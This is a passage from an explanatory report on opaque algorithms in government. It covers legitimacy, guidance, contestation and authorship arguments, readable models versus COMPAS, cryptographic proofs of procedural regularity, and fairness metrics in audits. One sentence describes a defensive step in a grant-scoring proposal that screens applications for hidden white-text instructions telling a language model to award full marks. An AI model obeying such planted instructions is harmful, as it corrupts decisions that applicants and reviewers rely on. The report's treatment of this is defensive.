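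The first premise of Danaher's argument requires ordinary citizens to understand the rule, at least in outline. He says it is not enough for a tax authority just to tell the public that its software picks out likely evaders, because citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors the software uses, though they need not follow every calculation. The benefits office from the earlier example would have to tell the public that irregular earnings and a recent move raise a claimant's score.

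Even so, Danaher does not conclude that governments should stop using these systems. He doubts that resistance would work, because the technology is already widespread and people often fail to notice it. He also doubts that it would be right. Software can help an understaffed tax authority find evasion, and a carefully built system might be less biased than officials are. He then considers four ways to keep the benefits while preserving participation:

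- **Human review.** A reviewer cannot assess a system that nobody can interpret. If only experts can interpret it, citizens and courts have to rely on them, which brings back rule by experts.
- **Better brains.** Drugs or implants might improve people's reasoning, an idea Danaher had defended earlier. But modest improvements would not enable anyone to follow a model with billions of components.
- **Watching the watchers.** Citizens could record officials with their own devices. This would give them more data, but no better grasp of how a system uses data.
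- **Personal software.** Each citizen could have an assistant that interprets government systems. Language models have since made such assistants ordinary, but Danaher's objection still applies. People would depend on whoever built the assistant, and deferring to it is not the same as understanding.

His best hope is to combine laws that require reviewable systems with technology that makes people better at reviewing them. That technology remains speculative, so in practice his position leaves a difficult trade-off between understanding and results.

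### Replies to Danaher

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. This is a useful correction because critics must then name the right at stake, such as a fair hearing or equal treatment. On this view, if an office could respect every such right and duty while using an opaque model, the opacity would not make its use of the model illegitimate.

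Volkov also argues that these duties do not seem to apply to algorithmic decision-makers in the relevant sense, so critics need new grounds for calling such decision-makers illegitimate. This argument may matter for a state that software governs, but it matters less for a benefits office, where officials chose the model and still have their duties to claimants whatever tools they use.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that opacity is itself a defect in legitimacy, however accurate the system is, because legitimacy depends on whether people can recognise power as rightful. It calls for a public framework with reasons that ordinary people can understand, but does not require people to be able to analyse every output in detail. This standard is closer to understanding the design than to understanding the rule.

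Another reply is that voters understand little of existing policy. Learning how a benefit formula works takes time, and one informed vote is very unlikely to change it, so most people reasonably don't bother. If legitimacy required ordinary citizens to understand the rules, much of government would fail that test even if it used no software. Danaher considers the similar point that people already defer to experts. He answers that this is a compromise they should overcome if they can, and that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. His answer makes understanding an ideal that governments meet to varying degrees, so opacity counts against a system, but good results could outweigh it.

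Most people cannot read a tax code, but accountants, lawyers and judges can. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (Pasquale, 2019) describes how TurboTax, a US tax preparation program, turns the law into questions that people with simple returns find easy to answer. The program may mislead them, but a specialist who suspects a mistake can compare its questions with the statute. A learned model's scores are not based on a statute, so even a specialist has nothing to compare them with.

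The important difference is therefore between rules that some independent person can understand and rules that nobody can. This makes the legitimacy argument more plausible but less demanding, because citizens would only need access to specialists who do not work for the government. Danaher would worry that citizens were still depending on an elite.

### Guidance: knowing what the law requires

The argument from guidance is about obeying the law rather than judging it:

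1. Law should let people decide for themselves how to act within its limits.
2. They can do this only if they can find out what it requires before they act.
3. People cannot find out in advance what an opaque rule will require.
4. Therefore, an opaque rule cannot do what law is supposed to do.

The first two premises are old. In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave a well-known list of what the rule of law requires, and Jeremy Bentham had compiled one about 150 years earlier. *The Death of Law?* (Endicott and Yeung, 2021) similarly says that central parts of a community's life need rules that are clear, open, stable and general, and that apply only to future conduct.

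The third premise is weaker, because a microdirective such as "82" on a dashboard is clear. Endicott and Yeung accept this. They imagine a "legal satnav", a phone app that tells people their legal position more clearly than any lawyer could, and agree it would remove many disputes about how a general rule applies to a particular case.

They object that such a system would replace law with management, the direct control of particular actions. They defend two principles. *Private agency* requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves. *Public agency* requires the community to act through officials and institutions that can show their reasons. A driver who receives one command at a time can obey every command and still be unable to plan ahead. Someone deciding whether to take a job 90 kilometres away, for example, would not know how long the drive would legally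 take next winter.

Endicott and Yeung accept that general rules fit some cases badly and that officials may enforce them capriciously. But an official who applies a general rule can cite it as a reason for acting other than his or her own wishes. If a model produces the commands, all the state does is order people to obey them, whatever they are. Endicott and Yeung would allow personalised commands in areas of government that do not need general rules or human judgment.

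A supporter of microdirectives could answer part of this objection by proposing that drivers be able to ask about future journeys. The system might tell them that the limit on a given road will be 64 in rain and 82 when it is dry. People could then plan, though they still would not know why the numbers differed. The guidance argument on its own therefore shows only that the people bound by a rule, or their advisers, must understand what it requires before they act. Endicott and Yeung need their argument about public agency to show that someone must also understand how the system produces its answers.

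The argument also has little force against rules that impose no duties. A benefits claimant can learn from benefits law that she must report her income truthfully. The office's risk score only determines whose claims investigators check, so she can comply without knowing that it exists. The office might also say that publishing the score's factors would help people cheat. Danaher notes that Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale dismissed the same worry about credit scores because they saw no credible evidence for it. But if the office stopped payments during an investigation, claimants would have good reason to want to plan around the score.

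Telling people how to get a different result without explaining the reasons can also give officials too much power. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk examines *counterfactual explanations*, which tell people what would have to change for them to get a different result. For example, an applicant for a residence permit might learn that he needs more money in the bank. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to obey, and they could not ask how moving house would make the child safer. The state would gain power over how they live, even though the explanation would help them get what they want.

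This example is hypothetical, and human caseworkers can give equally intrusive instructions. Pamuk replies that parents can argue with a caseworker. That reply depends on the next argument, about disputing decisions.

### Contestation: disputing a ground that nobody can state

This argument concerns people who have already received a decision:

1. A person should be able to dispute a decision that harms her.
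2. To dispute it properly, she must know its ground, meaning the facts behind it and why they led to this result.
3. If nobody can state the ground, she can only correct the facts or object in general terms.
4. Therefore, someone must be able to state the ground of every harmful decision.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defended an individual right to explanation in a 2022 article. Such a right requires that the person affected and whoever hears her appeal understand the case. Pasquale also wants the reasons to come from a responsible person, in ordinary language. He gives the example of a red-light camera whose fines are taken straight from drivers' bank accounts with no appeal. No official's bias would affect the fine, but Pasquale thinks automating it only moves responsibility to the people who wrote the software.

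The argument is stronger when the opaque output is itself the reason for the decision. If the benefits office investigates the claimant who scored 74 and demands repayment, it has to prove the overpayment with evidence such as payslips. She can dispute that evidence without knowing anything about the model. She cannot dispute why the office picked her, but the score is not its reason for claiming the money. In bail cases, the prediction is often the reason for keeping someone in jail. A defendant cannot produce evidence of what he would have done if released, so he can only dispute the prediction, and to do that he needs to know what it is based on.

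Governments could also let a reviewer ignore the score and decide the case again. This would give people a remedy without an explanation, as long as reviewers judged the case independently of the score. Researchers have tested in experiments whether they do. Courts have begun to rule on how much explanation the law already requires.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, extends the argument from individuals to the public. He thinks officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, because it authorises them to govern. Any reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether officials have a right to their power and are using it properly. He imagines a town that selects 100 residents at random as litter constables, tells only those residents and keeps no record. One of them orders you to pick up litter that you did not drop. She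 cannot show that the town gave her any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to do so.

Under this duty, officials must be able to explain decisions if citizens ask, but they need not explain every one, and they can often explain the system as a whole. Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, whether small changes in the facts would reverse its results, and who is responsible. He does not think they need the technical details of a complex model. His example is Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of debt notices to people who had received benefits. An explanation of its decisions showed that it averaged people's income, a rule it should not have applied.

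Lazar also responds to the argument that measured results can be enough, as they sometimes are in medicine. Patients may reasonably prefer a drug that works to one that doctors can explain, but he points out that medicine has trials, trusted doctors, and shared interests between doctors and patients. Governments often lack all three. He goes too far when he says that randomised trials are inconceivable for bail decisions. In the New York bail study, the nearly random assignment of cases served a similar purpose to a trial. Still, such a comparison applies to groups of defendants rather than to the individual who wants to appeal.

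Lazar also replies to the claim that officials are as opaque as software. An official can explain a decision without revealing her private thoughts, by describing the procedure, the evidence, the stated reasons and the source of her authority. This is a good answer to people who say that nobody can meet a duty of explanation. But Lazar accepts that a public body could give the same kind of account of an algorithmic system, so his argument leaves more room for opaque models than Danaher's does. He still wants developers, where possible, to build models that show how much each factor contributed.

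### Authorship: who made the choices

The last argument is about the people who build and adopt a system:

1. Decisions about who bears the burdens of a public policy should be made by people with the authority to make them, who must answer for them.
2. Building an algorithmic rule involves many such decisions.
3. Supervisors who see only the results may not know what these decisions were or who made them.
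4. Therefore, people with public authority must understand the design.

The benefits office's threshold shows why the second premise is plausible. At 70 points, the model flags 500 claims, of which 300 contain errors and 200 do not. Suppose that at 60 points it would flag 900, of which 400 contain errors and 500 do not. The office would catch 100 more errors, but would also investigate 300 more people who had done nothing wrong. Calculation can't determine whether that is worthwhile, yet a programmer could make the decision by changing one number in a settings file.

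In *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) argues that using computers to try to remove uncertainty from law would move discretion into the choice of variables, training data, thresholds and exceptions rather than eliminate it. He is criticising *The Legal Singularity*, a 2023 book by Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie, who reply to critics that legal uncertainty already favours people who can afford lawyers. Markou agrees that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but says the contracts and purchasing decisions behind government software are even less open to the public.

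Measuring results cannot supply the missing authority. Yeung's definition of algorithmic regulation, which Endicott and Yeung repeat, describes systems that adjust themselves to reach a goal set in advance from outside the system. Lazar adds that governments often leave technical work to contractors, who have no authority to adapt the law when they turn it into code.

When the pandemic cancelled A-level exams in 2020, the UK government graded students using a formula based on each school's past grades, teachers' rankings of their students and earlier exam results. Pamuk reports that almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and that good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the overall distribution of grades close to that of previous years. With this explanation,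 people could connect the harm to officials' choices. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department left their posts.

This formula was hand-coded rather than learned, but the case supports the claim that people need to understand the design. It also supports measurement, because the public discovered the problem from the pattern of results. Pamuk's own proposal combines understanding and measurement. She lists five things a government could justify: the result in a particular case, the rule, the goal, the way developers trained the system, and its effects on society. She wants officials to focus on defending the last three in public. The goal and the training are parts of the design, while officials can learn the effects only by measuring them.

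Pamuk thinks the grading formula met Lazar's conditions, because the education secretary had authorised it, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on legally protected grounds. People were angry about a political judgment about fairness. This is a reasonable warning against treating legal procedure as sufficient, but Pamuk understates how much the two agree, since Lazar also wants officials to reveal the value judgments in a system's design so that the public can object to them.

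Publishing information does not guarantee a public debate. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released a lot of material about the tool that helps its staff decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. Researchers used that material to reach conflicting conclusions about racial bias. Pamuk complains that officials never defended their choices in a forum that reached the families most affected. This argument therefore requires more than experts who can inspect a design. The officials who adopt a system must also understand the main choices in its design, and legislators and the public must be able to challenge those choices.

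Opponents can fairly reply that legislatures have always left details to officials, and that a caseworker may apply a private, unwritten threshold. As Kleinberg and colleagues argue, software at least turns the threshold into a number that someone can find and debate. The authorship argument therefore supports recording who made each important choice and making that person defend it, whether or not anyone can follow the finished model, but it doesn't justify preferring paper rules.

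### One system, different objections

A single system can satisfy some of these arguments and fail others. The table applies them to three examples from earlier in the report.

| Argument | Speed commands from an opaque catalogue | An opaque score that selects benefit claims for checking | A regulation drafted by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Applies, because nobody can follow the catalogue | Applies unless the public knows which factors matter | Mostly does not apply, because people can read the text |
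| Guidance | Applies to planning, but not to the next stretch of road | Mostly does not apply, because benefits law states the duties | Does not apply if the text is clear |
| Contestation | Applies, because nobody can say why the limit was 82 | Applies to the selection, but not to a debt that the office must prove | Does not apply if officials can show how the text covers the case |
| Authorship | Applies to choices below the level of the legislature's goal | Applies if nobody with authority chose the threshold | Applies if nobody can say who chose a provision, or why |

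The benefits office could, for instance, clearly explain every claimant's score to her and still let a contractor choose the threshold. If a legislature debated that threshold instead, a claimant could still have no way to find out why she scored 74.

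## Readable models and verified procedures as alternatives

Some researchers argue that governments don't have to choose between understanding a rule and measuring its results. One proposal is to use models simple enough for people to read. Another is to prove mathematically that an office applied the same rule to everyone, even if the rule stays secret. A third is to record the reasons for a system's design and how officials used it.

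### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

A *readable model* is simple enough that a person can follow how it gets from the facts to the result. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that public bodies should use such models when a decision can seriously harm someone. The common alternative is to keep an opaque model and add an *after-the-fact explanation*, in which a separate model gives a simplified account of the opaque model's output.

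Rudin points out that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases. If it matched the model perfectly, the office could discard the model and use the explanation instead. If it matches in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and a claimant cannot tell which group her case is in.

An explanation can also match the results and still give the wrong reasons. Models that predict re-arrest usually use age and criminal record but not race. Because race is correlated with both, an explanation that wrongly attributes a model's predictions to race could still match them quite well. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It fitted the COMPAS scores with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

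### Three rules beside COMPAS

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin compares it with a list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
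4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules with the lowest score, which is the share of past cases the list gets wrong plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.005, the program adds a rule only if doing so corrects at least five more cases in every thousand. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let the program discard most of them without checking them and find the best one in under a minute.

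*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017), which Rudin co-wrote, tested lists of this kind on ten portions of the Florida data. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS 66.0%. The results varied by almost two percentage points between portions, so it is fair to call the two equally accurate.

The short list is easier to check and to challenge. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, but a defendant can check his age and number of prior offences in a minute. Anyone can also see that the list treats young men more harshly than young women, and object to that. A judge can see that it leaves out how serious the current charge is. COMPAS leaves this out too, but Rudin suspects that many judges do not know that.

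But both tools are wrong about a third of the time. Among people who are not arrested again, both also wrongly predict arrest for a much larger share of black people than of white people. Nobody could learn this just by reading the rules, which do not mention race. Researchers had to count the errors, so a readable model still needs measuring.

We also can't learn much about complex learned models from the comparison, because COMPAS is not one. Experts designed it, and Rudin believes people could read it if its owner published the formula. The Florida test therefore shows that a product with a secret formula was no better than a free public rule.

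### Why very different models can be equally accurate

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about complex models. It compared seven methods of predicting loan defaults, using credit records with 23 variables. Their accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. A model that people can read scored highest, and an eight-layer neural network scored 72.2%. A single decision tree with seven possible endpoints reached about 72%.

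The models reached these similar scores by relying on different variables. The researchers scrambled one variable at a time and measured how much worse each model's predictions became. Scrambling an outside estimate of the borrower's risk increased one opaque model's error measure by 18%, but the readable model's by only 1%. The readable model depended most on the number of credit inquiries in the past six months.

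The statistician Leo Breiman named this the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why it should make accurate readable models common:

1. Many outcomes depend partly on chance. Two people with identical records may behave differently, and no model can predict the difference from those records.
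2. A very complex model can fit these accidents in old data, but it then does worse on new cases, so developers have to simplify it.
3. Many different models capture the predictable part about equally well.
4. If there are many good models, and simple models can closely imitate complex ones, some of the good models will probably be simple.

This makes a good readable model likely, but not certain, and somebody still has to find it. Governments also get more choice. For the COMPAS data, another program listed the 1,365 best small decision trees. An office could search such a list for the tree with the fairest pattern of errors and lose little accuracy.

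However, equally accurate models can give different results for the same person. Someone refused under one model could reasonably ask why the office did not choose another under which she would have been accepted. The office cannot answer by citing accuracy, since both models are equally accurate, so it has to defend a choice that people made.

### Where readable models fall short

Rudin limits her claim to most problems with tabular data and uncertain outcomes. Images are different because a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so a more complex model can keep improving without just fitting chance patterns in the data. She accepts that very large neural networks now dominate work on images and language. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) finds that governments widely use opaque systems because these perform better on unstructured material and on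 data with very many variables.

Researchers have made some image models more readable. Rudin describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head. It is about as accurate as the network it was built from. It is harder to imagine a similarly readable language model that assesses a ten-page letter of appeal.

An office can sometimes avoid this problem by dividing the task, as with the speed camera that combines a learned model and a hand-coded rule. The car's owner can check the model's reading of the number plate against the photograph. A benefits office could likewise use a language model to find dates and payments in a claimant's letters, then apply a readable rule to them. This works if people can check the extracted facts, but not if the model has to judge whether a letter is believable.

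Recent evidence is mixed even for tables of data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), an opaque model had an AUC of 0.917 and a readable one 0.900. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above one who does not, so the opaque model ordered about 17 more such pairs correctly in every thousand. The study also found that predictions built from after-the-fact explanations were nearly as accurate as the opaque model's, and concluded that the evidence leaned against Rudin's view.

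That answers only part of her objection, since an explanation that wrongly cites race could also predict well. While developing their test, the researchers also found that the obvious way to read the output of LIME, a popular explanation tool, reversed every explanation. An office without a similar check might miss this mistake.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (October 2026), which studies how to allocate kidneys from deceased donors, is closer to a public programme. It compared readable rules with an opaque model on historical cases. Where two readable models certified a decision, using the rules lost essentially no accuracy. Most of the extra errors came from cases that only one of the models had certified. Some of the cases they left unresolved may suit a more complex model. This suggests that an office could use readable rules for the clear cases and treat the rest separately,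 though according to the study, low error on past cases does not ensure good recommendations in future.

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, reject after-the-fact explanations as firmly as Rudin does, but think readable models are sometimes meaningfully less accurate and that policymakers should acknowledge this openly. Rudin has suggested two laws. One would ban an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. The other, weaker law would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker law fits the mixed evidence better, because it would make an office show how much accuracy it gains from an opaque model. Researchers have separately tested in experiments whether readable models help the officials who use them.

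### Proving that a visa lottery was fair

Publishing a readable rule does not prove that an office used it, and some rules, such as those for choosing tax returns to audit, may need to stay partly secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) addresses both problems by arguing that offices should prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that they decided every case under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently.

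Verified procedures rely on two tools. The first, a *cryptographic commitment*, works like a sealed envelope. A program turns a file into a short code and an opening key, and the office publishes the code. Nobody can work out the file's contents from the code. If the office later reveals the file and the key, anyone can check that they match the code, and it is practically impossible to make a different file match.

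A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. In a standard example, two millionaires want the richer one to pay for lunch. They can use the method to find out who is richer without either learning how much money the other has.

Kroll and colleagues apply these tools to the US diversity visa lottery, which offers 50,000 permanent-resident visas a year to people from countries that send few immigrants. Software puts each country's applicants in random order, and the government selects from the top of each list. In the 2012 lottery, programming errors and lax management led the government to announce incorrect results. Some people also suspect that the government favours its friends, and this suspicion can expose winners to reprisals at home.

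Publishing the software would not settle these doubts. It takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody can repeat the draw and get the same result. Applicants also do not want their names made public. The redesigned lottery would work as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the State Department publishes a commitment to its software and a random number of its own.
2. After people have applied, it publishes a commitment to all the application data.
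3. A public ceremony, like the draw in a state lottery, produces another random number. The department combines this with its own number and information from each application. The software uses the result, called a seed, to calculate every random choice, so an auditor with the files can repeat the draw exactly.
4. The department announces the winners and publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, applied to the committed data, produced this result.
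5. If someone challenges the draw, a court or auditor can make the department open the commitments, and can check that the software follows the statute.

An unsuccessful applicant would then know that nobody had moved her down the list, without seeing anyone else's application. She would be less sure that every entry came from a real person. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that officials might add false entries, and that ruling this out requires further techniques from research on secure voting. They also warn that an office must build these protections into a system from the start.

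An office could use similar proofs to show that its software does not use religion, or that changing an applicant's gender would not change the result. But someone has to think of each property and define it precisely before anyone can prove it.

### Consistent rules can still be bad rules

Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity does not make a rule good policy. This limitation matters less in the visa lottery, because Congress chose the rule publicly and applicants know that chance decides who wins. It matters much more for a risk score. The benefits office in the earlier example could prove that it had applied the same model to every claim, even though most of its mistakes affected people with irregular hours.

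Governments could use the same methods even when the law is secret. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes them for court surveillance orders. Judges, law enforcement and companies would publish commitments to their actions, prove that they had behaved consistently, and release overall statistics. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes a way to prove that secret government records comply with rules that are themselves secret. This might catch an official who broke the rules, but the public still could not judge whether the rules were acceptable.

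Another limit is the amount of computation required. Researchers writing for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called their system for zero-knowledge proofs about machine learning a first step, and had yet to extend it beyond logistic regression, a fairly simple model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers such proofs impractical for large language models and proposes special hardware instead.

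In this April 2026 proposal, a public funding agency uses a language model to score applications and draft comments for a human panel. The agency keeps its scoring guide secret so that applicants cannot tailor their applications to the model. It publishes digital fingerprints of the approved model, guide and instructions, and runs the model in a protected part of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read. The processor signs a report of what it loaded, which an auditor can compare with the published fingerprints.

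Each application also gets a signed record that links the applicant's original file, the cleaned-up text given to the model, and the model's scores and comments. If an official later changed a score, the signature would no longer match the record. The cleaning step checks for hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page telling the model to award full marks, and records what it finds.

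Auditors would have to trust the maker of the processor. They would also need someone independent to keep the list of approved versions, since an agency that controlled the list could approve any version it liked. Bicakci describes a design but doesn't report a trial, and says the record would not prove a score fair or scientifically correct. A rejected applicant could be sure that nobody had edited the model's comments, but not that the comments described what had led to her score.

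### Recording the reasons for a design

Selbst and Barocas propose judging a model by how people developed it. To do this, reviewers need records of the developers' choices and of how people use the output to make final decisions. For example, a lender that wants to avoid defaults will train a different model from one that wants the highest profit, and nobody can judge that choice from the formula alone.

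Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data with no obvious connection to repaying loans. Black applicants sue because the model rejects them more often. If the law required an intuitive connection, the lender would lose, because its engineer could only point to a pattern in the data. With good records, she might show that her team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including it reduced the racial gap. The court could then consider a good reason for using data that seems unrelated to repayment. Developers might publish such records in an impact assessment, or disclose them during a lawsuit.

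Selbst and Barocas wrote about private companies and expressly set aside the due process questions that arise when governments use algorithms. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh want organisations to keep broader records and logs that let reviewers assess individual decisions as well as the whole process. The details would depend on the system and its purpose.

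In the benefits office, these records might include the instructions to the contractor, the name of the person who set the threshold at 70, the model version, the facts entered for each claimant, and what the investigator did after seeing the score. A reviewer could then tell whether a mistake came from the data, the model or the investigator. The office could also publish a cryptographic commitment to each day's log so that nobody could change the log without being detected.

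### A refusal that nobody can explain

Even when a decision is well documented, the person affected may not learn the reason for it. Suppose a city can afford hardship grants for only some of the tenants who apply. It uses an opaque model with 80 variables to predict who will lose their home within six months without a grant. The council debated this goal in public, and independent experts approved the data. The developers also tested readable models. With the same number of grants, the city would have reached 600 of the 1,000 households that later lost their homes if it had used the best readable model, and 680 if it had used the opaque one.

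One tenant needs a score of 40 but gets 38. The log shows that the city entered her facts correctly, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that it used the approved model. When she asks why she scored 38, the developers change each fact in turn, but no single change moves her score by even one point. Selbst and Barocas recognise that when many facts each matter a little, a full list of reasons is as hard to understand as the model, and a shorter list is arbitrary.

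The city can defend its decision to use the model, but it cannot tell her why it refused her. Without that reason, she cannot argue that the model weighed her circumstances badly, only that the city should ration grants differently. By the standard of the contestation argument, the city has failed her, however carefully it kept its records.

The city could reply that a readable model would have missed 80 more households in serious trouble. This is a strong argument, but the city can make it only because it tested readable models and recorded the results. If the difference had been five households, the city would have found it much harder to justify refusing tenants without giving any of them a reason.

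With a readable model, the tenant could have understood the rule and her own case, but not why the council chose to predict evictions or why it preferred this model to others that were just as accurate. Documented justification explains those design choices, and the logs add the facts of her case, but neither explains how those facts produced a score of 38. The cryptographic proof gives her none of the three kinds of understanding, though it rules out tampering and preserves the model for a court to examine. To provide all three, the city would have to use a readable model and also document its choices.

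## How an audit by metrics works

A *metric audit* computes specified statistics about a system, such as its error rates for different groups, and compares them with a standard. This is only part of the auditor's work. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes seven stages of an audit, which Ojewale and colleagues proposed after interviewing experts and reviewing 435 auditing tools. Auditors first discover that a system exists and whom it might harm, then choose the norms to judge it by. They collect data, either through access that the operator provides or from outside, and analyse how the system performs. Finally, they explain the results and press for change. An invented benefits office can illustrate the analysis.

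### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims in a year, and 1,000 of them contain errors. A learned model flags 1,000 claims for investigation, and 400 of those contain errors. These numbers are invented and differ from those in the earlier examples. Suppose, for now, that the auditors know which claims contain errors.

| | Contains an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
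| Flagged | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 600 | 8,400 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Three statistics describe most of what matters in this table.

- *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that the model rightly flagged. Here it is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%.
- *Recall* is the share of all claims with errors that the model flagged. This is also 400 out of 1,000, but only because the office happens to flag as many claims as contain errors.
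- The *false positive rate* is the share of correct claims that the model flagged, which is 600 out of 9,000, or 6.7%.

Investigators notice low precision because it wastes their time. The finance ministry will worry about recall, since it loses money on the errors that the office misses. Honest claimants care about the false positive rate because it measures how likely they are to face an investigation.

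Whether 40% precision is good depends on the alternative. If investigators had picked 1,000 claims at random, they would have found about 100 errors, so the model finds four times as many for the same work. Overall accuracy would be a poor standard here, because the model classifies 8,800 of the 10,000 claims correctly, or 88%, while a program that never flagged any claim would get 90% right.

### Equal precision, unequal error rates

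The auditors now divide the claims into two groups. Group A made 8,000 claims, of which 600 contain errors. Group B, perhaps people with irregular hours whose earnings are harder to report, made 2,000 claims, of which 400 contain errors. In each group the model flags 500 claims, and 200 of those contain errors.

Precision is 40% in both groups, so the office can say that a flag is equally reliable in both. But the model flags 300 of the 7,400 correct claims in group A, a false positive rate of 4.1%, and 300 of the 1,600 correct claims in group B, a rate of 18.8%. An honest claimant in group B is more than four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A.

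The argument over COMPAS, the US risk score, was about the same pattern. ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind the score, replied that defendants with that label reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both statements were true and that the first followed from the second because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending.

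Her result takes a few lines of arithmetic:

1. Let *p* be the *base rate*, the share of a group's claims that contain errors. If the group made N claims, then pN contain errors and (1 − p)N are correct.
2. Let TPR, the true positive rate, stand for recall. The model rightly flags TPR × pN claims.
3. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, stand for precision. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 40% precision, that makes 1.5 wrong flags for each right one.
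4. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
5. Dividing this by the number of correct claims, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate, FPR. The N cancels out.

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A this gives 0.081 × 1.5 × 0.333, or 4.1%. For group B it gives 0.25 × 1.5 × 0.5, or 18.8%. The office can change precision and recall by adjusting the model, but the first term depends only on the claims, and it is about three times as large for group B. If precision and recall are the same in both groups, the false positive rate in group B has to be about three times as high. With equal precision and recall, the false positive rates can be equal only if the groups have equal base rates or the model never flags a correct claim.

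Suppose the engineers could tune the model in three ways.

| Version | Group | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | 500 | 200 | 40% | 33% | 4.1% |
| | B | 500 | 200 | 40% | 50% | 18.8% |
| Equal precision and recall | A | 600 | 240 | 40% | 40% | 4.9% |
| | B | 400 | 160 | 40% | 40% | 15.0% |
| Equal recall and false positive rate | A | 733 | 240 | 33% | 40% | 6.7% |
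| | B | 267 | 160 | 60% | 40% | 6.7% |

Every version flags 1,000 claims and finds 400 errors, so the overall statistics give no reason to prefer one. Under the last version, honest people in both groups are equally likely to be investigated. But two-thirds of the people investigated in group A have done nothing wrong, compared with 40% in group B. Someone in group A could complain that the office investigates her on weaker evidence.

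To get this result, the office would probably have to use a higher threshold for group B and so treat two people with the same score differently. Chouldechova thinks unequal precision may be the best choice in some cases, and mentions separate thresholds as a way to achieve it. But *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of how the US Internal Revenue Service selects tax returns for audit, notes that the legality of correcting for bias remains uncertain.

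To choose between these versions, people have to decide which burden is worse, and that depends on facts that aren't in the table. If an investigation means a short phone call, the gap in false positive rates may not matter much. If it means the office suspends payments for six weeks, then under the original model honest claimants in group B lose on average about six more days of benefit than those in group A. The reason for the different base rates matters too. If group B makes more errors because the office's form is confusing for people with irregular pay, the office has a weak case for making them bear the extra burden. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Amsterdam's officials had to make this kind of choice for a real welfare fraud model.

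After choosing a statistic, auditors still have to decide how to compare it between groups, such as by difference or by ratio. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) show that when programmes serve people in strict order of priority until resources run out, the ratio between two groups' chances can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. Their subject is help such as housing, but investigators are scarce too. With 1,000 investigations, the office opens 6.25% of the claims in group A and 25% of those in group B, a gap of almost 19 percentage points and a ratio of four. Suppose a budget cut leaves only the 100 claims with the highest scores, and 90 of them come from group B. The gap falls to about 4 points, while the ratio rises to 36. The office and its critics could therefore truthfully report opposite effects of the cut, depending on whether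 they used the gap or the ratio.

### The errors that nobody looks for

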